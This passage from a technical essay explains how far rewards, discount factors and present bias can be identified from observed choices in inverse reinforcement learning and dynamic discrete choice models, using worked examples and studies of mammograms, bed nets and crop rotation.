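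r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + V(s) − β E[V(s′) | s, a].

The observer knows everything on the right-hand side of the equation except V. Cao and colleagues show that any function of the state can serve as V, and that each choice gives exactly one reward. Two rewards that fit the same policy can therefore differ only through their value functions, and the rewards always differ by a shaping term. The n free numbers in their count are the n values of h.

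Setting V to zero everywhere leaves r(s, a) = ln π(a | s), so the logarithm of the observed probability is a reward that fits the policy perfectly. The exponentials of these rewards are the action probabilities, which add up to 1 in each state, so the logarithm of their sum is 0 and every state has the same value. This resembles the greedy pair of Armstrong and Mindermann, in which the reward is for doing whatever the policy prescribes. The planner here does look ahead, but because every state has the same value, looking ahead doesn't favor any action.

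*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from this solution because an ordinary classifier trained to predict the demonstrator's actions supplies it directly. The existence of this solution also means that a good fit is no evidence that a method has found the right reward, since a method that has learned only the policy can fit just as well.

As long as the transitions and the discount factor don't change, an observer can use ln π as the reward to rank policies, and even to find one that beats the demonstrator's. This works because shaping changes the total reward of every policy that starts in state s by the same −h(s), so the difference between two policies stays the same. On task A with κ = 1, working and then claiming earns −0.54 − 0.05 = −0.59 under this reward, and not working earns −0.87. The difference is 0.28, the same as under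 the original reward.

The observer can't compare starting points, because h can differ from state to state. In a one-off choice, the log-odds equal the difference in immediate reward between two actions, but Magnac and Thesmar show that the observer generally can't recover this difference once actions lead to different states. The observer can still compare whole plans that start on the same evening. For example, an observer who knows the discount factor could learn how the student values writing tonight and resting tomorrow, relative to resting on both nights, if she chooses freely from then on. Abbring and Daljord fairly complain that such pairs of plans seldom match anything an economist wants to know.

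### Anchor actions

Researchers usually choose one reward from the class by naming an anchor action, whose reward they assume they know in every state. In most studies the anchor is doing nothing or leaving, and its reward is assumed to be zero. This adds one assumption per state, which is exactly the number needed to single out one reward.

The proof that it works is short, and econirl's *Identification and Anchors*, part of the documentation for a software package that estimates such models, sets it out in steps. Call the anchor a₀ and its known reward r₀(s). The softmax formula gives Q(s, a₀) = V(s) + ln π(a₀ | s), and the soft Bellman equation gives Q(s, a₀) = r₀(s) + β E[V(s′) | s, a₀]. Putting them together,

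V(s) = r₀(s) − ln π(a₀ | s) + β E[V(s′) | s, a₀].

Only V is unknown in this equation. If it had two solutions, their difference D would satisfy D(s) = β E[D(s′) | s, a₀]. The largest absolute value of D would then be at most β times itself, which is possible only if D is zero everywhere, because β is below 1. So the equation has one solution. The observer then computes Q(s, a) = V(s) + ln π(a | s) for every action and subtracts β E[V(s′) | s, a] to get the reward.

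The term −ln π(a₀ | s) measures how much more the state is worth than the anchor action alone. A person who rarely picks the anchor must have something much better available. In the running example, the anchor at the later stage is declining the prize. The person declines 4.7% of the time, so the later stage is worth −ln 0.047, or about 3.05.

The method needs demonstrators who choose the anchor at least occasionally in every state. If they rarely do, a small error in estimating its probability becomes a large error in its logarithm. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* offers an alternative that doesn't depend on any single action. The researcher picks a reference policy μ and assumes that its average reward in each state is a known number g(s). Averaging the formula for r over the actions of μ gives an equation with the same structure as before:

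V(s) = g(s) − Σ_a μ(a | s) ln π(a | s) + β Σ_a μ(a | s) E[V(s′) | s, a].

The same argument shows that it has only one solution. An anchor action is the special case in which μ always picks a₀.

This normalisation is useful because researchers can sometimes measure an average reward when they can't measure the reward of any particular action. In the paper's medical example, the reward is a patient's health outcome, and a separate set of records gives patients' conditions and outcomes under standard care, but not their treatments. The average outcome for each condition is then g(s), and μ is the doctors' own policy. In an experiment with 20 actions, combining two data sets this way recovered the reward more accurately than methods that used an anchor action and the behaviour alone. I think this kind of normalisation is more promising because its numbers come from outcome data instead of convention.

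Some conventional anchors are more believable than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serial fiction online and pay by the episode. The anchor is giving up on the story, which has a reward of zero and means reading no further episodes. This is a natural choice, but it assumes that readers' alternatives are equally attractive whenever they stop. For example, a commuter stuck on a train and a parent with a crying child would both get a reward of zero for closing the app.

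### When the anchor is wrong

A researcher cannot detect a mistaken anchor from the data, because the recovered reward still belongs to the class that fits and the model still reproduces the policy perfectly. Suppose the anchor's true reward is b(s) and the researcher sets it to zero. Let D(s) be the total discounted b that the person would collect by taking the anchor action forever, starting in state s. Subtracting the equation for the researcher's V from the equation for the true V shows that the recovered reward is the true reward shaped by h = D.

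If b is the same in every state, so is D, and every reward is off by the same constant, which is harmless. If b varies, the rewards for the other actions are also off, by amounts that depend on where those actions lead.

Suppose a researcher sets the student's reward for resting at zero, but resting makes her feel guilty, more so as the deadline approaches and less so once she has written some pages. By writing now, she reduces the guilt she will feel later. The researcher's model leaves out guilt, so it counts this benefit as part of her reward for writing and overestimates how much she likes to write. The model would match her choices exactly, but it could predict that she would keep writing if the conference dropped its deadline, when she would go to bed.

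The next table gives exact numbers for three rewards in the running example, all of which fit task A with κ = 1. In the first, declining the prize is worth 0, as before. In the second, it is worth −1, perhaps because the person feels foolish about having worked for nothing. The third is the logarithm of the policy. The last column again shows what happens when a coin toss decides whether the person may claim the prize.

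| Reward | Work | Don't work | Claim | Decline | Work chosen with the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining is worth 0 | −2.72 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 23.2% |
| Declining is worth −1 | −1.72 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 33.3% |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.54 | −0.87 | −0.05 | −3.05 | 58.2% |

Under the present rules, all three rewards give 58.2% for working and 95.3% for claiming. With the coin toss, their predictions differ. The third absurdly predicts that halving the chance of a prize does not change the person's willingness to work for it, because the stage at which they could claim it is worth nothing under this reward.

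The general reason is that the shaping term contains an average over next states, and that average uses the old transition probabilities p. If the new ones are λ, the terms in h no longer cancel. Compared with a reward properly shaped for the new environment, r_h is off by

β (E_p[h(s′) | s, a] − E_λ[h(s′) | s, a]),

which usually differs from one action to another. A change in the discount factor upsets the cancellation too.

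This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, because their reward depends on the next state as well as the current state and action. Their shaping term uses the state s′ that the person actually reaches, so the terms still cancel when the transitions change. A reward of the form r(s, a) instead contains an average of h(s′) over the old transitions, which an observer can't remove without knowing h.

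Economists therefore have no neutral choice of anchor. According to Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, in *Identification of Counterfactuals in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, researchers often impose such restrictions to predict the effects of a new policy, and those predictions can depend on the restriction. Some counterfactuals are the same for every reward in the class, but a researcher has to check this case by case.

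Observing the person under changed rules would be better than assuming an anchor. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant when the planner is known. If patience is also unknown, one more environment may not be enough. Suppose the observer introduced the coin toss and found that the person now works a third of the time. That would fit equally well with someone with κ = 1 who hates to decline and someone with κ = 0.67 who doesn't mind declining.

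## What observing several environments adds

Suppose an observer knows that a person deciding whether to work for a prize gives the later stage its full weight, and the observer sets the value of not working to 0. If the rules change so that a coin toss decides whether the person may claim the prize, the observer can infer from how often the person works what declining the prize is worth to them. Watching for longer under the old rules could not have revealed this value.

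### How a second environment removes shaping

This works because each environment has its own shaping terms, and a reward that fits behaviour in two environments must differ from the true one by a shaping term of each. If the first environment has transition probabilities p and discount factor β, and the second has λ and β′, there must be functions h and g of the state such that

h(s) − β E_p[h(s′) | s, a] = g(s) − β′ E_λ[g(s′) | s, a] for every state and action.

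Constant functions always solve this equation, and Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if no other functions do. Their theorem covers two softmax demonstrators who have the same reward function but face different transition probabilities or have different discount factors. If the two environments are value-distinguishing, at most one reward function fits both demonstrators, up to an added constant that does not affect their choices.

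Suppose the student is either behind schedule or ahead of it each evening. If she writes, she will be ahead the next evening with probability 0.8, and if she rests, with probability 0.2. Her discount factor is 0.9. Writing lowers her reward by c, and an evening spent ahead gives her Δ more reward than one spent behind. Since the probabilities are the same whether she is ahead or behind tonight, the long-run values of the two states also differ by Δ. Her log-odds of writing are therefore −c + 0.9 · (0.8 − 0.2) · Δ, or −c + 0.54Δ. On a harder paper, where writing puts her ahead with probability only 0.5, they are −c + 0.27Δ.

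| Worth of being ahead, Δ | Cost of writing, c | Writes, first paper | Writes, harder paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 52.0% | 38.7% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 52.0% | 45.3% |
| 0 | −0.08 | 52.0% | 52.0% |

The three rewards differ only by shaping terms, so they predict the same behavior on the first paper. An observer who also sees her write 38.7% of the time on the harder paper can solve for Δ = 2 and c = 1.

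Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into one that a computer can check. Let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of the next state after action a, let P′_a be the same for the second environment, and let I be the identity matrix. For each action, put I − βP_a and I − β′P′_a side by side, then stack the results. With n states, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1, where the rank is the number of independent rows. For the student's two papers, the matrix is

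| | h, behind | h, ahead | g, behind | g, ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write, behind | 0.82 | −0.72 | 0.55 | −0.45 |
| Write, ahead | −0.18 | 0.28 | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| Rest, behind | 0.28 | −0.18 | 0.28 | −0.18 |
| Rest, ahead | −0.72 | 0.82 | −0.72 | 0.82 |

The first row minus the second equals the third minus the fourth. This is the only linear relation among the four rows, so the rank is 3, as required.

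A large change in the environment can still be useless if it doesn't alter the difference that the demonstrator's actions make. If the student loses a co-author and her chance of being ahead falls by 0.2 whatever she does, to 0.6 after writing and 0 after resting, her log-odds remain −c + 0.54Δ, and the rank for this pair of environments is only 2. Such failures seem to be special cases, though. Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 in each of 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions.

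Observing two demonstrators with the same reward but different known discount factors can substitute for observing several environments. Someone with the student's tastes but a discount factor of 0.45 would write 38.7% of the time on the first paper, which also lets an observer work out Δ and c. In general, this works only if the demonstrator's actions can change the expected next value of every non-constant function of the state. It is less clear where an observer would find two people known to have the same tastes but different discount factors.

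A second environment also makes the model testable. Any policy in a single environment fits some reward, but the student's two papers give four log-odds (one per state and paper) and only three unknowns. Under the model, the harder paper must lower her log-odds of writing by the same amount whether she is behind or ahead. If they fell by 0.54 when she was behind and by 1 when she was ahead, no single reward could explain both papers, and the observer would have to give up either the softmax planner or the assumption that her tastes stayed the same.

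### When only transfer matters

Some rewards cannot be identified no matter how many environments are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an exogenous variable, such as the weather, that evolves independently of the demonstrator's actions and the rest of the state. The student may enjoy sunny evenings, but she cannot make the sun shine, so her enjoyment never affects her choices and no record of them can reveal it.

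This ignorance does not affect predictions of her choices as long as she cannot control the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer. Every reward that fits the first two environments leads to the best policy in a third if and only if observing a demonstrator in the third would not narrow the set of rewards further. They also express this condition as a comparison of ranks. For example, the first paper alone is enough to predict the student's behaviour after she loses her co-author, even though it leaves Δ unknown. It would not be enough to predict whether she would move to a sunnier city if she had that option.

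One test of the condition used a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its choices. Full recovery of the reward required a rank of 799, and two versions of the model with different volatility gave only 552. The transfer condition still held for a third version at least fifteen times as volatile. In a second test, on a grid of squares with random wind, four demonstrators facing different wind patterns were enough to recover a reward that, although wrong, produced the right policy under winds none of them had faced. Further demonstrators added nothing.

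Transfer between environments need not work in both directions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a pair of environments in which a reward taught in the first works in both, but a reward taught in the second can fail in the first.

### Why the rank is not enough with finite data

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example of what can go wrong when the observer has only a finite sample. The example has two states, with rewards of 1 and 0 per step. In the first environment, the probability that the next state is the zero-reward state is 75%, whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, this probability is 25%, except that one action in the zero-reward state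 raises it by a small amount δ.

The rank condition holds for any positive δ. But if δ is 0.01 and the discount factor is 0.9, a softmax demonstrator takes that action 49.8% of the time, and a demonstrator with the opposite reward takes it 50.2% of the time. An observer would need roughly 50,000 choices in that state for the gap to reach twice its standard error. With fewer, the true reward and its negative fit almost equally well, even though the observer knows the planner. Inferring the negated reward matters in a third environment, where the demonstrator can choose whether to stay in the good state. There, a softmax planner leaves the good state 34% of the time under the true reward and 64% of the time under the negated one.

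Cao and colleagues warned that their equations must be well conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies don't cause large errors in the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour later measured this risk by the angle θ between the two environments' sets of shaping terms, leaving out the constants that the sets always share. If the angle is small, a reward can nearly fit both environments and still be far from the true reward. Their upper bound on the regret in any new environment is proportional to ε / sin²(θ/2), so halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. Here ε is how far the demonstrators appear to fall short of the best policy under the learned reward.

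In the experiments, demonstrators crossed a grid with wind from the north in one environment and from the east in the other. Stronger wind widened the angle, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with relabelled actions. The bound is too loose to guarantee much in practice, because for softmax planners its constant grows exponentially with the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − β).

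### Choosing the environments

An observer who can design the environments can make them as informative as possible. Amin and Singh work out how to do this for a demonstrator who plans perfectly and whose reward depends only on the state. If the observer can set the transition probabilities at will, the procedure has two stages:

1. Pair off the states and let the demonstrator choose in each pair between staying put and moving to the other state. The preferred states go through to the next round, as in a knockout tournament, until one best state remains. A similar tournament finds the worst.
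2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α or the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α by repeated halving until the demonstrator is indifferent. The reward of the state, on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, is then 1 − α.

One environment can contain the gambles for all the states, so the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision.

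Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also simulated one who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. A greedy algorithm chose each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random ways of choosing mazes. With only one maze, the lowest such error was above 5.

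Villin and colleagues extend the idea to softmax demonstrators and finite data. Their method first cycles through a fixed list of environments as a warm-up, then repeatedly picks the one whose best policy is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. They prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the worst regret across the list falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the list. For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term for the parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals. Reducing that term requires a better list rather than more demonstrations.

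The benefit of choosing which environment to observe depends on how unevenly the environments differ. In one experiment, each method saw 100 demonstrations from a list of ten random environments and was then tested on 1,000 new environments. When the listed environments were about equally different from each other, active choice hardly mattered, with a worst regret of 0.029 against 0.032 for taking the environments in turn. When they differed unevenly, the worst regret was 0.136 for the full method, 0.126 for a version without the warm-up and 0.196 for taking turns. Inferring a reward from one fixed environment gave 0.244, worse than the 0.200 from cloning the demonstrator's policy there.

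In a second experiment, with 100 mazes, the version without the warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking turns achieved with 100. This version lacks the theoretical guarantee, which depends on the warm-up. The full method, which includes the warm-up, caught up after about 60 demonstrations. Both results come from small simulated problems in which the demonstrators really were softmax planners. The method often chose mazes that nobody could solve. If walls block every goal but leave the rest of the maze open, a softmax demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all worth the same.

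### When the planner is unknown too

All these results assume that the observer knows the planner. An appendix by Villin and colleagues relaxes this slightly by letting the demonstrator act on a reward close to the true one, provided that it is the same reward in every environment. This covers a wrongly assumed noise level, which only rescales the inferred reward. A perfect maximiser would choose the same plans at either scale, but the error adds regret under the paper's measure, which includes the entropy bonus. The added regret grows at most with the square of the proportional error in the noise level, and more demonstrations do not remove it.

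Larger departures from the assumed planner are more serious. No environment can rule out the mirror image described by Armstrong and Mindermann, in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. On the student's two papers, Δ = 2 and c = 1 fit a softmax planner. Δ = −2 and c = −1 fit equally well if she chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of minus its long-run value. She would then love writing, hate being ahead and plan against her own wishes. The rank condition holds in both cases because it guarantees a unique reward for each assumed planner but doesn't determine which planner is correct.

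Nor do more environments help if the planner can change with the environment. The indifferent planner is the extreme case, but less contrived planners cause the same trouble. Suppose the person on task A works 58.2% of the time under the present rules and 23.2% with the coin toss, and declining the prize is worth 0. If the patience factor κ can differ between the two, all of these explanations fit:

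| κ, present rules | κ, coin toss | Cost of working, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.50 |

The lower rows describe someone who gives less weight to a later stage that they may never reach, which is a plausible bias. Observing a third set of rules would add one more equation but also one more unknown κ.

If κ is the same under both sets of rules, only the first row remains. Assuming the same planner everywhere, as Shah and colleagues do for groups of tasks, is not enough, because a planner takes the environment as an input and so can be patient under one set of rules and impatient under another. For the extra data to narrow the possibilities, the observer needs a formula for the bias with a fixed list of unknown numbers that keep their values from one environment to the next. The formula must also exclude mirror images, for example by requiring that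 better actions are more likely.

Choosing the formula for the bias is a substantive assumption about the person. Suppose the student believes that an evening's writing will put her ahead with probability 0.8, when the true probability is 0.5. On another paper, the true probability is 0.3. If her bias adds 0.3, she will believe 0.6. If it multiplies by 1.6, she will believe 0.48, and if she never revises her opinion of herself, she will still believe 0.8. Each formula treats her bias as the same on both papers, but an observer who picks the wrong one will misjudge her belief and attribute the error to her tastes. With enough environments, the equations outnumber the unknowns, so the data can refute some of these formulas.

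A bias can also be constant across environments and still go undetected. If the student exaggerates how bad it is to be behind, and does so equally on every paper, she acts exactly like someone who really minds it that much. Observing her in more environments then determines the exaggerated reward more precisely, but gives no evidence that it differs from the true one.

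## Separating impatience from dislike

Behaviour on task A alone can't show whether someone who avoids the work dislikes it or is impatient. Econometricians have gone further with impatience than with any other bias. Their main tool is the exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable changes a person's future prospects but not the immediate reward. If people respond to such a variable now, they must be looking ahead, and the size of the response shows how much weight they give to the future.

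Abbring and Daljord describe several studies that rely on this idea. In one, American patients with public drug insurance paid 25% of the price of their medicines until the year's spending reached $2,510, and then the full price until it reached $5,726. A prescription cost a patient the same at $1,000 of spending as at $2,400, but at $2,400 the patient was much closer to paying full price. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only after passing $2,510, while one who looked ahead would start earlier. In another study, drivers who collected reward points bought petrol more often as they got closer to a reward, although the points didn't affect the petrol itself.

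### Two tasks with the same work

Tasks A and B have this structure, because they require the same work but offer different prizes. The observer has one equation for each:

0.33 = −c + 3.05κ (task A)

−0.71 = −c + 1.31κ (task B)

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the cost and leaves 1.04 = 1.74κ. The patience factor is therefore 0.6, and either equation then gives a cost of 1.5. The observer can now rule out both the patient person who hates the work and the impatient one who enjoys it, although each fitted task A perfectly.

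The second task also makes some assumptions testable. An observer who assumes the person is fully patient (κ = 1) gets a cost of 2.72 from task A and 2.03 from task B. The same work can't have two costs, so the observer must give up either full patience or the assumption that the work is the same. If κ is free, the two tasks give two equations in two unknowns, and the observer can test little beyond whether κ lies between 0 and 1. A third task would give a proper test. If it required the same work for a prize worth 2, the person should work on it 44.4% of the time.

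Suppose now that the person dislikes the work in A by 0.3 less than the work in B, perhaps because people who offer bigger prizes also offer more interesting work. The same choices then imply κ = 0.43 and a dislike of 0.97 for the work in A. An observer who assumed equal dislike for both tasks would overestimate both the person's patience and their dislike of the work. The error in κ is the hidden difference in dislike divided by 1.74, the difference in the value of the later stage, so using two tasks whose prizes differ more would reduce the error.

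The observer might discover the mistake by adding a third task. If the person disliked its work as much as B's, they would choose it 41.0% of the time instead of 44.4%. But if the dislike fell linearly as the value of the later stage rose, the log-odds of working would still lie on a straight line however many tasks the observer added, and the observer would attribute the whole slope to patience.

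The calculation also assumes that the person claims prizes without bias, because the observer infers the values of the later stage from those choices. If a prize arrived a week after the person claimed it, impatience would affect that choice too, and the observer would undervalue the prize.

### The general condition

In the running example, we can work out the value of the later stage from the last choice without knowing how patient the demonstrator is. A problem that goes on indefinitely has no last choice, and the value of the future itself depends on the discount factor β. Abbring and Daljord show that an exclusion restriction still gives an equation in which β is the only unknown.

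Let a₀ be an anchor action whose reward is zero in every state, and write m(s) for −ln π(a₀ | s), which the observer knows. As with any anchor,

V(s) = m(s) + β E[V(s′) | s, a₀].

Let F(s) be the future advantage of some other action a over the anchor, E[V(s′) | s, a] − E[V(s′) | s, a₀]. The log-odds of a against the anchor are then

ln[π(a | s) / π(a₀ | s)] = r(s, a) + β F(s).

The exclusion restriction states that a has the same immediate reward in two states, so r(s₁, a) = r(s₂, a). Subtracting the equation for s₂ from the one for s₁ removes the reward:

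ln[π(a | s₁) / π(a₀ | s₁)] − ln[π(a | s₂) / π(a₀ | s₂)] = β [F(s₁) − F(s₂)].

Economists call an equation like this a moment condition. The left-hand side is the observed difference in behaviour. For the right-hand side, the observer repeatedly substitutes the equation for V into itself. V(s) then becomes the discounted sum of m over the states the person would pass through by always taking the anchor. The data supply m and, under rational expectations, the person's beliefs about the transitions.

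In a simulated example, women choose each period whether to work, and each is a novice, a learner or a seasoned worker, depending on her experience. Working is equally unpleasant for novices and learners, but it pays better for seasoned workers. A learner who works has a 75% chance of becoming seasoned, while one who stays at home may become a novice again. Novices work 44% of the time and learners 56%. Only a discount factor of 0.80 explains the difference.

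The method still needs an anchor. Abbring and Daljord prove that the anchor's reward can be any constant, or can vary between states in a way the researcher knows. If the researcher doesn't know how it varies, the equation gives the wrong β.

### Why there can be several answers

An exclusion restriction does not generally determine the discount factor β completely, though researchers often assume it does. β appears in the moment condition both as the multiplier and inside F, so a small response may come from an impatient person who cares little about a big difference in prospects, or from a patient person who cares a lot about the future but whose prospects hardly differ.

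Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two actions in which discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices. A reward ten steps ahead has practically no weight with the lower factor and 60% of its full weight with the higher one. The reward for the action that the restriction covers is about 0.08 with the lower factor and 0.28 with the higher one.

The number of answers is nevertheless limited. Moving everything to one side of the moment condition gives a power series in β, whose zeros are isolated unless the series is zero everywhere. It can't be zero everywhere if behaviour differs between the two states, or if the difference between them changes next period's incentives even for someone who gives the future almost no weight. In either case, only finitely many solutions lie below any given bound less than 1. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic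 Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) tightens this limit by rewriting the condition as a polynomial whose degree is at most the number of states, so there are never more solutions than states.

The equation has at most one solution when the anchor ends the problem or restarts it, as replacing a bus engine resets its mileage to zero. In either case, the value of taking the anchor is the same in every state, so F(s₁) − F(s₂) no longer depends on β and the equation becomes linear. The equation is also linear in the running example, because not working ends the task.

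A second exclusion restriction can eliminate the false answers. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90, a second allows 0.07 and 0.90, and the true value is 0.90. This works less well with real samples. After they added errors too small to change the second decimal place of any choice probability, the two restrictions no longer shared a solution. The estimated set was two separate ranges, 0.10 to 0.28 and 0.79 to 0.91, so a single best estimate could easily fall in the wrong one.

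Sometimes no β between 0 and 1 solves the equation, which means the data are inconsistent with the restriction or some other part of the model. Finding a solution is weaker evidence for the restriction, because the equation may have one even when the restriction is false.

### Present bias

Many people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but would rather have two apples in a year and a day than one in a year. A constant discount factor β can't produce both preferences if the apples are equally enjoyable on every date. Economists usually explain them by present bias, an extra discount factor φ on everything after now. The person gives a reward full weight now, φβ one period later, φβ² two periods later and so on, so φ affects the comparison between today and tomorrow but not the one between two days next year.

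In the running example, κ is the product φβ. A value of 0.6 could mean that the person has no present bias and a discount factor of 0.6, or that they have present bias (φ = 0.63) and a discount factor β of 0.95. Both explanations predict the same choices on both tasks. When the person decides whether to work on task A, working is worth 0.33 more than not working under either explanation. If the person compared the two options a day earlier, the advantage would still be 0.33 without present bias but 1.40 with it. A person with present bias might therefore welcome a push from a helper that a person without it would resent.

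The observer needs to see an earlier choice to tell impatience from dislike. Suppose the person must sign up a day before working. The second exclusion restriction is that signing up is equally tiresome for both tasks. On the day before, the work and the prize both lie in the future, so the prize counts β times as much as the work instead of φβ times. In the next table, everyone works on task A 58.2% of the time and on task B 32.9% of the time. The last column shows how much higher the log-odds of signing up are for A than for B.

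| Person | Present bias, φ | Discount factor, β | How often they expect to work on A | Difference in sign-up log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias | 1 | 0.6 | 58% | 0.28 |
| Biased and foresees it | 0.63 | 0.95 | 58% | 0.56 |
| Biased and doesn't foresee it | 0.67 | 0.895 | 77% | 0.56 |

The sign-up choices distinguish the first person from the other two, but not the second from the third, who wrongly expects to be free of present bias tomorrow. Economists call people who foresee their bias sophisticated, people who don't naive, and people in between partly naive. Choices at three stages and two exclusion restrictions therefore identify φ and β only if the observer already knows whether the person is sophisticated, naive or partly naive.

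Abbring and colleagues prove general results of this kind. Their results require at least two exclusion restrictions and three periods, since data from two periods identify only the product φβ. In a problem with a deadline, the number of pairs (φ, β) that fit the data is at most the product of the numbers of periods remaining at the two restrictions, except in special cases where the two equations share a factor. They assume that people are sophisticated, and their method does not readily extend to naive people.

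Even then, the two factors are hard to estimate separately. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million people with φ = 0.8 and β = 0.5. Their method recovered both numbers from the exact choice probabilities. In 100 simulated samples, however, the estimates were spread along the curve φβ = 0.4, so the method estimated the product fairly precisely but not the separate factors. This happens because φ and β appear almost interchangeably in the moment conditions, apart from one term that depends on events two periods ahead.

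Abbring and colleagues conclude that researchers should look more directly for reversals like the one with the apples. For example, someone who locks savings away for no immediate benefit shows that they expect to want the money too soon. *Identification of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Wang, Weiergraeber and Xiao, 2023) instead uses an action that ends the decision problem to identify the discount factors of both sophisticated and naive people. This method doesn't require fixing the reward of a reference action, but it does assume that rewards stay the same from period to period.

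### Mammograms

In the working paper *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010, final version 2015), Fang and Wang tried to jointly estimate ordinary discounting, present bias and how much of that bias people foresee. They wanted to know why about a quarter of the American women in their sample went without a mammogram, a test that is unpleasant now but useful later. The data, from a biennial survey of older Americans, covered 7,021 women aged 51 to 64 between 1996 and 2008.

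One of Fang and Wang's exclusion variables was whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after age 70. This helps predict how long the woman will live, but they assumed it does not change how unpleasant a mammogram is. They made the same assumption about age, race, marriage, education and health insurance.

Fang and Wang estimated a discount factor of 0.72 per two-year period and a present-bias factor of 0.72. They estimated that women expected a present-bias factor of 0.9999 in their future choices, which means that the women foresaw almost none of their bias. When Fang and Wang used information about fathers instead of mothers, the estimated discount factor rose to 0.80 and the present-bias factor to 0.75, while the expected present-bias factor stayed the same.

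Some of the exclusion restrictions are hard to believe. Insurance may pay for the mammogram, which would lower its immediate cost, but the model can attribute insured women's greater willingness to get one only to their future prospects. The estimated benefits also look too large. In Fang and Wang's first set of estimates, a mammogram lowers the odds of dying from any cause within two years by about 41%. They also cite evidence that screening women over 50 lowers deaths from breast cancer by 35%, but a 35% drop in deaths from one cause can't lower deaths from all causes by more than 35%. More likely, women who get mammograms are healthier or more careful in other ways. If women don't expect such a large benefit themselves, their reasonable doubts will appear in the estimates as impatience or present bias.

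A more basic problem is whether the data can determine these numbers at all. Fang and Wang argued that their model had more equations than unknowns, so the parameters were identified for almost all data sets. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that this claim is empty, because the theorem behind it implies that almost every conceivable data set fits no parameters. The data sets that the model can generate are a negligible fraction of the conceivable ones, and the theorem implies nothing about them.

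They illustrate the point with a model in which three observed numbers must each equal a₁ + a₂. Three numbers picked at random are almost never equal, so almost all data sets fit no values of a₁ and a₂. When the three numbers are equal, they determine only the sum, so no data could determine a₁ or a₂. Yet the model has three equations and two unknowns and meets Fang and Wang's definition of identification.

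The mammogram estimates could still be right despite this criticism, and Abbring and colleagues think that Fang and Wang's model may be identified. But Abbring and Daljord described the partly naive case as an open question, and naivety is Fang and Wang's most striking finding. Fang and Wang's small standard errors don't show that the data identify the parameters, because the formulas behind them assume it.

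### Bed nets

*Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models* (Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi, 2020) used data from a health programme that provided insecticide-treated nets to protect families in rural Odisha, in eastern India, from malaria. According to a seminar report by NCID, a development research centre, the programme covered five districts, and the study examined whether families bought a net and whether they later re-treated it with insecticide. Like signing up and then working, these choices come in sequence, and the family receives much of the benefit later.

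Mahajan and colleagues model a population that includes people with time-consistent preferences and both sophisticated and naive people with present bias. Under their conditions, the data determine the share of each type and the preferences of the consistent and sophisticated types. For naive and partly sophisticated types, the data determine only a set of possible preferences. This claim is more modest than Fang and Wang's and therefore more believable.

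They estimate that about two thirds of the sample have inconsistent time preferences, and that both the sophisticated and the naive are considerably present-biased. Present bias leads families to invest too little in nets, at a cost of about four times the price of a net. This cost can't be derived from behaviour alone, because calculating it requires counting the extra weight on the present as a mistake. Someone who thinks people are entitled to favour the present could accept every estimate of behaviour and reject the cost.

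### Weaker restrictions

An exclusion restriction requires two rewards to be exactly equal, but economists are often more certain about which of two rewards is larger. In the running example, an observer might assume only that the work in A is at least as costly as the work in B, since bigger prizes usually demand more work. The patience factor must then be at least 0.6. If it is also at most 1, the cost of the work in A lies between 1.50 and 2.72. This range is wide, but it rules out the possibility that the person enjoys the work.

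*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) develops this approach for ongoing problems, using restrictions that economic theory often implies, such as that a payoff rises with some variable or rises at a decreasing rate. Inequalities like these bound the discount factor, while equalities can narrow it to a few values or a single one. Some combinations of restrictions identify both the discount factor and the rewards without fixing the reward of any action, so no anchor is needed.

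Hao and colleagues apply the method to the crops that farmers planted in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. They analyse groups of fields with different crop rotation patterns separately, because payoffs and discount factors may differ between them. In one group, corn followed corn about 40% of the time. For these fields, the weak assumption that payoffs rise with market profitability puts the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. This rules out the entire range from 0.9 to 0.99, where most studies set the discount factor.

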